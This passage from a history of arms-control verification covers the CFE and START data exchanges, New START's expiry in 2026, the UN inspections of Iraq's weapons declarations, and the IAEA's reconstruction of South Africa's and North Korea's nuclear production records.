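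This broke no rule, because the baseline covered only what was in the area on the day of signature. The Soviet list could therefore be correct and complete and still give a misleading picture of what the army owned. Western governments objected that the equipment could be moved back. They also suspected that the list left out equipment even within the area it covered. They rejected a Soviet claim that the limits did not apply to three army divisions Moscow had reassigned to the navy.

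NATO states held up ratification until the Soviet Union made concessions. In a statement on 14 June 1991, it promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and it agreed to count the equipment of the reassigned divisions. The pledge covered only about a quarter of the equipment that had been moved east. The other governments could press for it because they could compare the new figure with an earlier one that the Warsaw Pact itself had published.

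The CFE exchange then continued every year until Russia stopped taking part in December 2007. Russia withdrew from the treaty altogether in November 2023.

### How well the START data held up

The START figures caused less trouble. In its 2010 compliance report, the US State Department concluded that Russia had stayed within the treaty's central limits for all 15 years, but that several long-standing disputes about implementation were still unresolved when the treaty expired.

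Confidence in the declared data came from repeated checks, since any of the hundreds of later notices and visits might contradict a false entry in the first database. This confidence did not extend to missiles that had never been entered in the database.

### Why the stockpile talks failed

START limited missiles and bombers, and counted only the warheads it assigned to them. It did not cover stored warheads or the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which either country could make more. In September 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their governments would exchange detailed figures on their stockpiles of warheads and these materials, as they had already agreed to do for chemical weapons.

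American negotiators presented a draft agreement in 1995 that went further than any of the missile treaties by covering past dismantling and past production of fissile material as well as current totals. Russia did not formally respond, and the talks stopped before the end of the year.

Secrecy was the main obstacle to exchanging these figures. Both countries classified them, and they never completed the legal agreement they first needed to protect any secrets they exchanged. Relations were also getting worse, and Russian officials were reluctant to show a richer rival the state of their nuclear complex. In 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin planned to include measures on warhead stocks in a third START treaty, but the two countries never concluded it. The United States had already published a history of its plutonium on its own in 1996, and Britain later published similar histories, but Russia did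 not do the same.

Warheads were also harder to declare than missiles. By 1987 each side already had a fair idea of how many missiles the other had deployed, so a declaration revealed little and the recipient could check it at once. Neither side knew the other's warhead total nearly as well, so a truthful figure would have revealed a secret, and the recipient would have had no good way to tell it from a false one.

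### The end of the exchange

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would observe the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying data, and the United States then withheld its own. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the two governments agreed in June 2023 to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises.

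American knowledge of the Russian force soon became less precise, because satellites could not replace the evidence inspectors had gathered by counting the warheads on a few missiles. In its report on 2023, the State Department judged that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a small number for part of the year. The department could no longer certify that Russia was complying.

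In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Donald Trump declined it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day the news site Axios reported that negotiators had discussed keeping to the limits anyway. Axios did not report whether the arrangement would include verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted. The defence news site TWZ (2026) quoted the White House press secretary as replying "Not to my knowledge" when asked at a briefing whether there was a temporary agreement.

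Nothing has replaced the treaty. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they had set no timetable.

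As of December 2026, no treaty in force obliges the United States or Russia to tell the other how many long-range nuclear weapons it has. Separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 require the two countries to notify each other of launches and exercises, so New START's expiry did not in itself end that duty. These notices are meant to prevent a test or an exercise from being mistaken for an attack, and they contain no inventory. Russia's last full set of data under New START describes its forces as of September 2022. The American copy of the record does not list missiles that have left Votkinsk since the suspension, and a new treaty would have to begin with another baseline declaration.

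## Iraq's disclosures and its destroyed records, 1991 to 2004

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States had driven its army out by the end of February 1991. The UN Security Council then made an account of Iraq's weapons a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had repeatedly used poison gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and several governments suspected that it was also working on nuclear weapons. American and Soviet negotiators were still finishing START at the time, and neither superpower had asked the other for this kind of weapons history.

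### What the Security Council demanded

UN Security Council *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days from 3 April to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq also had to declare any nuclear weapons material and facilities, then give everything up for destruction or removal under international supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would carry out inspections, including at undeclared sites it chose, while the IAEA would handle the nuclear part. The Council would lift its ban on imports from Iraq, including oil, only once it agreed that Iraq had completed every step.

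Read literally, this was a demand for a baseline declaration, since Iraq only had to list what it held. The Council went further on 15 August 1991, after Iraqi soldiers had fired warning shots to stop inspectors from following trucks loaded with nuclear equipment. Its new resolution, 707, reprinted in the 1991 wire report *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs*, demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes as well as all its holdings, which made the account a historical declaration. Inspectors could now examine any records they wished, but neither resolution expressly required Iraq to keep its records. Resolution 707 did require Iraq to stop moving or destroying "any material or equipment" without UNSCOM's consent, but this clause did not mention documents.

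Neither text used the phrase "burden of proof". The burden fell on Iraq because Iraq disclosed first and the inspectors then checked its disclosures. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this by declaring that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or report that Iraq had fully disarmed. UNSCOM (1999) rejected the argument because Iraq controlled access to the most important information, so inspectors who had to prove its guilt could easily make mistakes.

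UNSCOM explained in its *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) that it also wanted the history because it planned to monitor Iraqi industry for years. If inspectors knew which production methods Iraqi engineers had mastered, they could concentrate on those methods inside the country and watch imports for equipment that Iraq could not make itself.

### Partial declarations and secret destruction

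According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. A revised version a month later added more chemical weapons. But Iraq had already decided to keep about two-thirds of its operational missile force.

In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996), Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, describes a pattern of "cheat and retreat" in which Iraqi officials would admit to an omission once inspectors had proved it, then present the amended account as complete. The declarations began to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq was telling the inspectors what they already knew. UNSCOM learned not to reveal everything it knew.

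Even a false declaration could help inspectors. Iraq at first said only 10 scientists had worked on biological warfare. Inspectors noticed that there seemed to be nobody between the top officials and the technical staff, and suspected that Iraq was hiding its senior weapons scientists. They eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

Iraq also tried to keep documents from inspectors. In September 1991 an IAEA team found papers on the nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials took some of them back, and held the team in the car park for four days when it refused to give up the rest. They let the inspectors leave with the papers after the Security Council threatened to use force.

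In March 1992 Iraq declared another 89 missiles and more chemical weapons, and announced that it had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer. Iraqi crews had blown up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down other weapons. Resolution 687 had required international supervision, so destroying the weapons without it breached the resolution and left inspectors without their own count.

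Iraq later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual record of this destruction. In a November 1997 letter, quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' Iraq collection, Iraq explained that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This explanation is hard to believe, since Iraq had accepted Resolution 687 in April 1991. It is also hard to reconcile with the inventory of destroyed missiles that Iraq had given UNSCOM two years before the letter.

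Iraq also used the secret destruction to hide other activity. By 1995 UNSCOM had established that Iraq destroyed only 83 of the 89 missiles it claimed to have destroyed. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide undeclared engine and flight tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. A state that uses up a missile in a secret test can account for it by adding one to the number it says it destroyed, and the claim is hard to disprove if nobody witnessed the destruction.

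Inspectors who reached Iraq's biological research laboratory at Salman Pak in August 1991 found bulldozed ground, melted ring binders and piles of ash. Iraqi officials blamed wartime bombing for the lack of documents. They later said the government had ordered all papers on the banned programmes to be destroyed, but UNSCOM found no evidence of such an order.

### The growth media

UNSCOM used foreign sales records to expose Iraq's biological programme. Bacteria grow in a nutrient material called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. Tucker reports that Western suppliers told UNSCOM they had sold Iraq nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone. The inspectors could trace only 22 tons of this.

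Iraqi officials replied that the other 17 tons had gone to four regional clinics for medical tests, and that all four had burned down in riots after the war. UNSCOM found three problems with this story:

- Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them more than 80 years.
- The types that Iraq had bought in bulk were not the ones that hospitals mostly use, but they suited anthrax.
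- Growth medium spoils soon after someone opens the package, so hospitals buy it in packets of a kilogram or less. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

Inspectors knew how much bacterial growth media Iraq had imported but could find no legitimate use for nearly half of it. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the media to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced such agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

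The growth media case shows that a demand for past records can work even when the state lies and has burned its files. Iraqi officials had to invent an explanation for the sellers' figures, and inspectors could check that explanation against how hospitals use growth media.

### The documents at the farm

On 7 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq had been threatening to end all cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. Within a week of Kamel's departure, Iraq dropped the deadline and invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, back to Baghdad. Iraqi ministers told Ekeus that Kamel had hidden information from both UNSCOM and themselves. They then admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq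 later revised the number of bombs to 157.

On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that he had still not received a single document. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that they stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and banned components. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear programme. The United Nations (1995) reported almost a million pages on the nuclear programme, including documents that Iraq handed over separately.

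Iraqi officials now changed their story about the burned papers. They said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents, and that security officers had collected the boxes without showing written orders or giving receipts. UNSCOM called the earlier claim of total destruction "patently false". It also doubted that it now had all the records, because the boxes held few on production or foreign purchases and none from the military industries' headquarters or the defence ministry's archives.

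Ekeus met Kamel in Amman on 22 August. According to *Note for the File*, UNSCOM's record of the conversation, Kamel said he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and missiles too. But he said Iraq had kept missile blueprints, nuclear designs on microfiche and two launchers, and that officials had asked staff to take documents home. He thought the inspectors were facing "a new war of searches". He said Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the first inspection visits, and told the inspectors not to underestimate themselves. He was vague about some other dates, and UNSCOM had good reason not to rely on his word, because he had helped to run the concealment. He returned to Iraq some months later and was killed.

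In June 1995, two months before the farm documents were found, Ekeus told the Security Council that Iraq had done most of what it had to do on missiles and chemical weapons. After the discovery, UNSCOM had to revise its favourable findings, and from then on it insisted on documents or physical evidence. It admitted in 1999 that it had generally reached those findings by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

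Iraq began to submit new disclosures. UNSCOM rejected the missile account of November 1995 but accepted another, from June 1996, as a basis for further work. Over seven years Iraq supplied three formal accounts of its chemical programme and about 20 sets of clarifications. It also submitted several biological accounts after August 1995, but UNSCOM and outside experts judged them incomplete. UNSCOM said it could not calculate any biological material balance because it had no firm figures for production or disposal.

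### What UNSCOM could account for by January 1999

UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began three days of air strikes. In January 1999 it sent the Security Council a final set of accounts. The best of them covered the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
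| Used in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some launches |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of some tests |
| Used in the 1991 war | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation of nearly all launches |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own count |
| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and dug-up remains of 83 engines |

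UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles it had imported. It could check the total without relying on Iraq's word because the only known supplier had handed over its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. UNSCOM was less sure about missiles that Iraq had built itself. The inventory of destroyed missiles listed seven of these, but inspectors never found their remains.

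Chemical bombs were much harder to account for because UNSCOM had no comparable total from an outside source. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* reports that Iraq declared more than 200,000 chemical and biological munitions, filled and empty, for the whole life of the programmes. Iraq said it had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled ones between 1982 and 1988. Inspectors could check what was left, but they had little evidence of what Iraq had bought, made or dropped on Iran, partly because former suppliers and their governments often failed to answer UNSCOM's requests.

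In July 1998 an inspector at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions that the Air Force had used against Iran. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector. Judging by what inspectors had seen, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared.

Round, invented totals illustrate the effect on the balance. Suppose Iraq says it acquired 30,000 bombs, dropped 20,000 and had 10,000 left in 1991, and that inspectors have accounted for all 10,000.

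| | Iraq's account | If Iraq dropped 6,000 fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Dropped on Iran | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected remainder in 1991 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Accounted for by inspectors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missing | 0 | 6,000 |

All the inspectors' counts at depots and destruction pits were still correct, but they now had 6,000 bombs to find. Cutting the figure for wartime use by 30 percent raised the number of bombs expected to remain by 60 percent, because that number was a small difference between two large ones. UNSCOM wrote that the document invalidated the starting point of its accounting for the weapons left in 1991. Iraq had declared only about 3,000 chemical bombs still filled after the war, so the discrepancy was twice the stock that inspectors had been working through.

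The document did not prove that the 6,000 bombs existed. It might have omitted some squadrons' missions, or Iraq might have overstated its purchases by 6,000, in which case there would be no gap. An official who had lost the wartime files, for example, could have calculated the number dropped by subtracting the remaining stock from an estimated total, and his figures would have added up even if the total was wrong. UNSCOM needed the document back, along with an explanation, to determine which possibility was correct.

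#### Shells, bomb parts and nerve agent

The other, smaller gaps included 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, that Iraq said it had lost shortly after the 1991 war. Iraq argued that nobody needed to look for them because their contents would have decayed long ago. But inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells from a former storage site, and tests in April 1998 showed that the mustard in them was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

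Iraq said it had made 1,550 R-400 bombs, some for chemical and some for biological agents, and had secretly destroyed more than 1,000 of them. UNSCOM could not count about 500 of the destroyed bombs because of their condition, so it looked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections instead. Since each complete bomb needed one, the number of tails would set an upper limit on the number of bombs, although it could not show how many Iraq had filled with anthrax. Iraq supplied the information about the tails, but the inspectors left before they could finish checking it at the sites.

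UNSCOM had even less information about VX, a nerve agent that Iraq had hidden until inspectors uncovered evidence of it. Iraq eventually declared it had made 3.9 tonnes. It provided production documents for 1988 but nothing verifiable for 1990. Iraq said it had poured 1.5 tonnes onto the ground. Inspectors found chemical traces at the dump, but they could not tell from soil samples whether the quantity was 1.5 tonnes or much less.

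UNSCOM had high confidence in its figures for items that Iraq had presented to inspectors, less in those for items that the 1991 bombing had destroyed, and least in those for items that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. For example, it could not verify the fate of 15,000 rockets because Iraq had melted them and could show only metal ingots.

UNSCOM believed the missing papers still existed because Iraq had often said a document was lost, only for inspectors to find it or for Iraq to produce it later. This inference was fair in general, but it gave Iraq no way to show that any particular document was gone.

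### Samples taken too late

After UNSCOM's withdrawal, the Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC later reviewed why inspectors had taken so long to uncover parts of the programme. Its *Examples of lessons learned* attributes much of the delay to late or limited sampling.

Inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, in September 1991. Iraq had cleaned the plant before they arrived. They took several samples from the equipment, and the one laboratory that tested them found no biological agents. The inspectors noticed air defence units around the site and bunker-like buildings, but they doubted that anyone would make dangerous bacteria with such poor safety equipment. Iraq had accepted greater risks to its workers than they expected. Nobody took samples before 1995 at a vaccine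 factory in Al Dawrah that had also made biological agents.

The delays were longer for VX. Inspectors found traces of it on production equipment only in 1997, after they knew which plant Iraq had used. They first checked fragments of destroyed missile warheads in 1992 but did not test them thoroughly until 1998. One laboratory then found breakdown products of VX, which contradicted Iraq's claim that it had never put the agent into weapons. Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories tested more fragments, which by then had been in the desert for seven years. All three found a compound that forms during decontamination, but only one reported a possible trace of nerve agent, which was not necessarily VX.

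UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should routinely take samples at the start, even without prior suspicion. It changed its rules so that at least two outside laboratories would test each sample, with one portion going to Iraq and another staying with UNMOVIC for reference. It also recommended keeping samples long enough to retest them with better methods, since even extensive sampling in 1991 might have missed agents that later instruments could detect. In effect, this extends the retention duty from the state's documents to the inspectors' own evidence. UNMOVIC also warned that a negative result can mislead inspectors and that the state can use it to support its case, as happened at Al Hakam.

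### The 2002 declaration and the invasion

Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. That month the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages and said it had no banned weapons. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, told the Council in January 2003 that most of the declaration was a reprint of earlier documents and that it seemed to contain no new evidence on the open questions.

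Iraq eventually handed over the Air Force document. Blix reported that it listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February he cautioned the Council against assuming that this agent existed, but he did not rule it out.

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said that Iraq had once had some 30,000 munitions that could carry chemical agents, that inspectors had recently found 16, and that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for the other 29,984. The following week, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about 6,500 bombs and 550 mustard shells that Iraq had not accounted for, and estimated that it had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. Powell credited Hussein Kamel's defection with forcing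 Iraq to admit that it had produced VX, but did not mention that Kamel had also said the weapons had been destroyed.

In the last weeks before the war, Iraq tried to rebuild the record it had failed to keep. It gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who, it said, had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. It also proposed to measure the anthrax it had dumped in 1991 by analysing the soil. Blix pointed out that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still have to establish how much anthrax Iraq had produced. In March UNMOVIC completed a list of unresolved issues, in 29 groups, with steps Iraq could take on each. The list included VX, anthrax, the R-400 bombs and the mustard shells. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

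The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country, questioned officials and read captured files. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, published its main report in autumn 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made more. It also judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. But Iraq had tried to keep its expertise, and Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of the programmes once sanctions ended. The group found a few dozen old chemical munitions. The New York Times reported that American troops had found about 5,000 by 2011, all made before 1991 and many corroded.

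### Real deception and a false conclusion

The case for demanding records is strongest for the years up to 1995. Iraq lied about its missiles and VX and denied its entire biological programme for four years, and inspectors exposed these lies largely with import figures, documents and questions about the past. If Iraq had been required to declare only its current stocks, inspectors would have had much less to contradict. Iraq might also have kept Al Hakam, which UNSCOM blew up in 1996, as an animal feed plant.

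After 1995 the inspectors' demands yielded less and less. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, published three years before the invasion, the former UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter (2000) argued that the requirement to account for every weapon had become "a trap". He thought that Iraq no longer had meaningful quantities of chemical or biological agents, or the means to make them while inspectors monitored its factories. But UNSCOM could not say so, because Resolution 687 allowed no finding short of complete disarmament. Iraq said that it had no more documents, which left inspectors trying to prove a negative. Ritter proposed that the Security Council judge Iraq by its remaining capability instead.

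Ritter was right about the stockpile. He thought that chemical weapons from the mid-1980s would have decayed, but the purity of the mustard shells shows that inspectors could not assume this of every agent. He argued more persuasively that a few hundred shells had little military value because a serious attack would need thousands. UNMOVIC's review also supports his confidence in monitoring. It found that Iraq built no missiles beyond the permitted range while inspectors were watching between 1991 and 1998, and resumed such work only after they left. UNSCOM could reply that it had learned where to monitor by investigating Iraq's past weapons work.

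Iraq's incentives to complete the account had also weakened. Resolution 687 had promised that sanctions would be lifted once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, records that in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright opposed lifting them automatically at that point and implied that they would stay while Saddam Hussein ruled. The Survey Group later found that Saddam Hussein also wanted to remain ambiguous so that Iran would believe he might still have chemical weapons.

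Iraq's record of lying made it reasonable to suspect that the missing weapons existed, but the gap in its records was weak evidence, since bad bookkeeping could also have produced it. UNSCOM and Blix mostly called such items "unaccounted for", which was accurate. Governments mistakenly treated the size of the gap as an estimate of what Iraq had, and the inspectors could no longer correct them once the invasion had begun.

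During the occupation of Iraq, the Survey Group had access to any site and could question the people who had run the weapons programmes. It still could not complete the account, and reported that Iraq had not adequately explained how much VX it had made or whether it had put any into weapons.

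## Nuclear production histories in South Africa, North Korea and Iran, 1991 to 2026

While UN inspectors were searching Iraq, two countries that had been making nuclear material for years gave the IAEA their first full lists of it, South Africa in October 1991 and North Korea in May 1992. Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA inspected its declared plants, so the agency no longer took such lists on trust and tried to check both against each country's production history.

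### South Africa's enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope bomb makers need. An enrichment plant splits it into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a large leftover stream with less, called depleted uranium. Weapons designers usually want uranium enriched to about 90 percent. From 1978, South Africa produced highly enriched uranium without international inspection at a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria.

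By the end of 1989 South Africa had built six nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Workers melted down the uranium. On 6 September 1991 the state arms company, Armscor, returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the enrichment plants. South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

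South Africa then listed the uranium in its initial report without mentioning that most of it had been in bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to disclose weapons they had before joining. The IAEA's member states asked the agency's director general, Hans Blix, to verify that the list of uranium was complete.

### Fifteen years of operating records

South Africa first offered the IAEA the pilot plant's operating records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency's team welcomed the offer but did not think it was enough. South Africa then added the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a larger plant that made reactor fuel, and a history of uranium imports and transfers. There were too many records to read in full, so the team made random checks and looked closely at periods when output had risen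 or fallen.

Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, and the 1992 report called it fortunate that South Africa had not destroyed them. The IAEA's rules required plants to keep records for at least five years, so South Africa broke no IAEA rule by keeping them longer. However, in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation among former inspectors recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, the team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, said that "luckily" the South Africans "hadn't followed the rules".

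The team began with a material balance for uranium-235. Enrichment does not create or destroy these atoms, so the quantity that enters a plant should equal the quantity in the enriched product plus the quantity in the depleted uranium, apart from losses. Invented figures show why this is harder than it sounds:

- A plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 700 kilograms of uranium-235.
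- Its enriched product contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235.
- The other 430 kilograms should be in just under 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.43 percent.
- If the staff recorded 0.41 percent, the account is short by about 20 kilograms.

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring a nearly worthless by-product could therefore make it appear that most of that amount was missing.

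The real balances did not add up at either plant. The Atomic Energy Corporation explained that managers had measured the enriched product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, because it was worth little. They had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment and weigh what was inside. The corporation had calculated annual figures for missing material for financial purposes, but the IAEA team considered them too uncertain to use.

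The team could avoid relying on the depleted uranium by estimating how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. The operating records showed which stages had been running, how much electricity they used, and what the staff had fed in and taken out. These records agreed with one another and with the declared output, so anyone hiding a production run would have had to alter all of them consistently. The team also received technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant's process. Such losses reduce the output an inspector should expect, so it mattered that staff had written the reports while the plant was running and not in answer to the IAEA's questions.

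One inspector recalled having to "recreate the operations, 15 years with hand calculators". He never doubted that the logs were authentic, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had written them. The IAEA still had the logs tested. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take small samples, and several countries' agencies, including the FBI, dated the ink and paper. Perricos said that the agencies all reached the same result and that the IAEA had never checked records this way before.

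To complete the balance, the team also had to estimate how much uranium had ended up in waste, which was stored in thousands of drums on a hillside at Pelindaba. To sample the drums at random, inspectors had to reach some in the back rows, where there were cobras and pythons.

The imports were harder to check because South Africa had bought uranium abroad without telling the IAEA and would not name the sellers or show the shipping documents. Some of this uranium was already slightly enriched, which would let a plant make more bomb-grade uranium for the same effort. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that South Africa had fed this material into the enrichment plants. But it could not compare South Africa's figures with a supplier's, the way UNSCOM later did for Iraq's growth media.

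In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but that the discrepancies remained. Four more visits followed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that further study of particular operating periods had greatly reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The team now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent and that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The team left the larger plant's discrepancy for later because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

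Neither report gives the discrepancies or the declared stock in kilograms, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the uncertainty left in 1993 amounted to a small fraction of the material needed for a bomb or enough for more than one.

### South Africa's weapons papers

The accounts had also raised the question of why South Africa held so much highly enriched uranium, and the government had not answered it. The country's Safari research reactor used some, but Perricos said the reactor could not explain a stock as large as the one inspectors found. He thought the IAEA would have had to say so itself if the government had not come forward.

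On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. A week earlier he had ordered the programme's documents destroyed, and officials finished the day before his speech. South Africa kept its production records, which inspectors needed for the uranium balance, but destroyed most of the papers on the weapons themselves. It then invited the IAEA to examine the weapons programme, which the treaty did not require.

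De Klerk's speech changed the significance of one of the agency's earlier visits. In 1992 the team had followed a tip to Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, where it saw an Air Force building with a large concrete ramp inside. The team correctly reported that it had found no evidence of nuclear tests there, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for underground tests. Inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and concrete in July 1993.

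Enough weapons records had survived for a partial check. Logbooks listed the parts that went into each device, and the inspectors matched the identification numbers on the remaining parts to the logs. They also audited every transfer of bomb-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor and concluded that all of it had come back. They could not audit the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices, because both organisations had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no records of it. South Africa had not recorded the dismantling of its first device either.

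The inspectors recommended that South Africa keep the archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroy it. Perricos remembered trucks carrying the papers into the desert, where the inspectors and South Africans burned them. His own notes went into a safe in Blix's office, and he did not know what happened to them after that.

The IAEA had good reason to want the weapons papers destroyed, because they could help someone build a bomb. A duty to keep every record would preserve that danger. But the records that mattered most for completeness were an enrichment plant's registers of uranium and electricity, which are much less useful to a bomb maker.

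### North Korea's single campaign

North Korea's programme relied on plutonium. Some of the uranium fuel in a reactor turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate out by dissolving the fuel. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had carried out a single reprocessing campaign (one continuous run of the plant), in 1990, and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. It had started the reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1986, and IAEA inspectors had not observed the first six years of operation.

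IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and sent the swabs to laboratories abroad, which could estimate when the plutonium had been separated. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so a fresh batch of plutonium starts with almost none. If R is the amount of americium divided by the amount of plutonium-241 still left, the age of the batch in years is approximately:

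age = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

If three samples taken in mid-1992 had ratios of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.16, their ages would be about one, two and three years, which would date the separations to 1991, 1990 and 1989. Plutonium from a single campaign should give a single date. Mixing residues from different years can produce a date between them, which tends to hide campaigns, but mixing cannot make one campaign look like three.

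The real samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The laboratories also found that the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented as its product. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so a mismatch in the proportions means the waste and the product came from different batches of fuel.

This was strong evidence that the declaration was false, but it did not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, because a smear on a glove box looks much the same whether grams or kilograms have passed through. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* cites an estimate of no more than 10 kilograms before 1994. The plausible range therefore ran from less than 100 grams, too little for a bomb, to enough for one or two.

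### The demand for a special inspection

Waste from reprocessing could have narrowed this range, since it contains the residue of all the fuel that passed through the plant. American satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that appeared to hold such waste, and North Korea had declared neither as a nuclear site. In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of both. The IAEA can request one when it decides the information a state has supplied is not enough for it to do its job.

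North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board backed Blix, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended this decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, but still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

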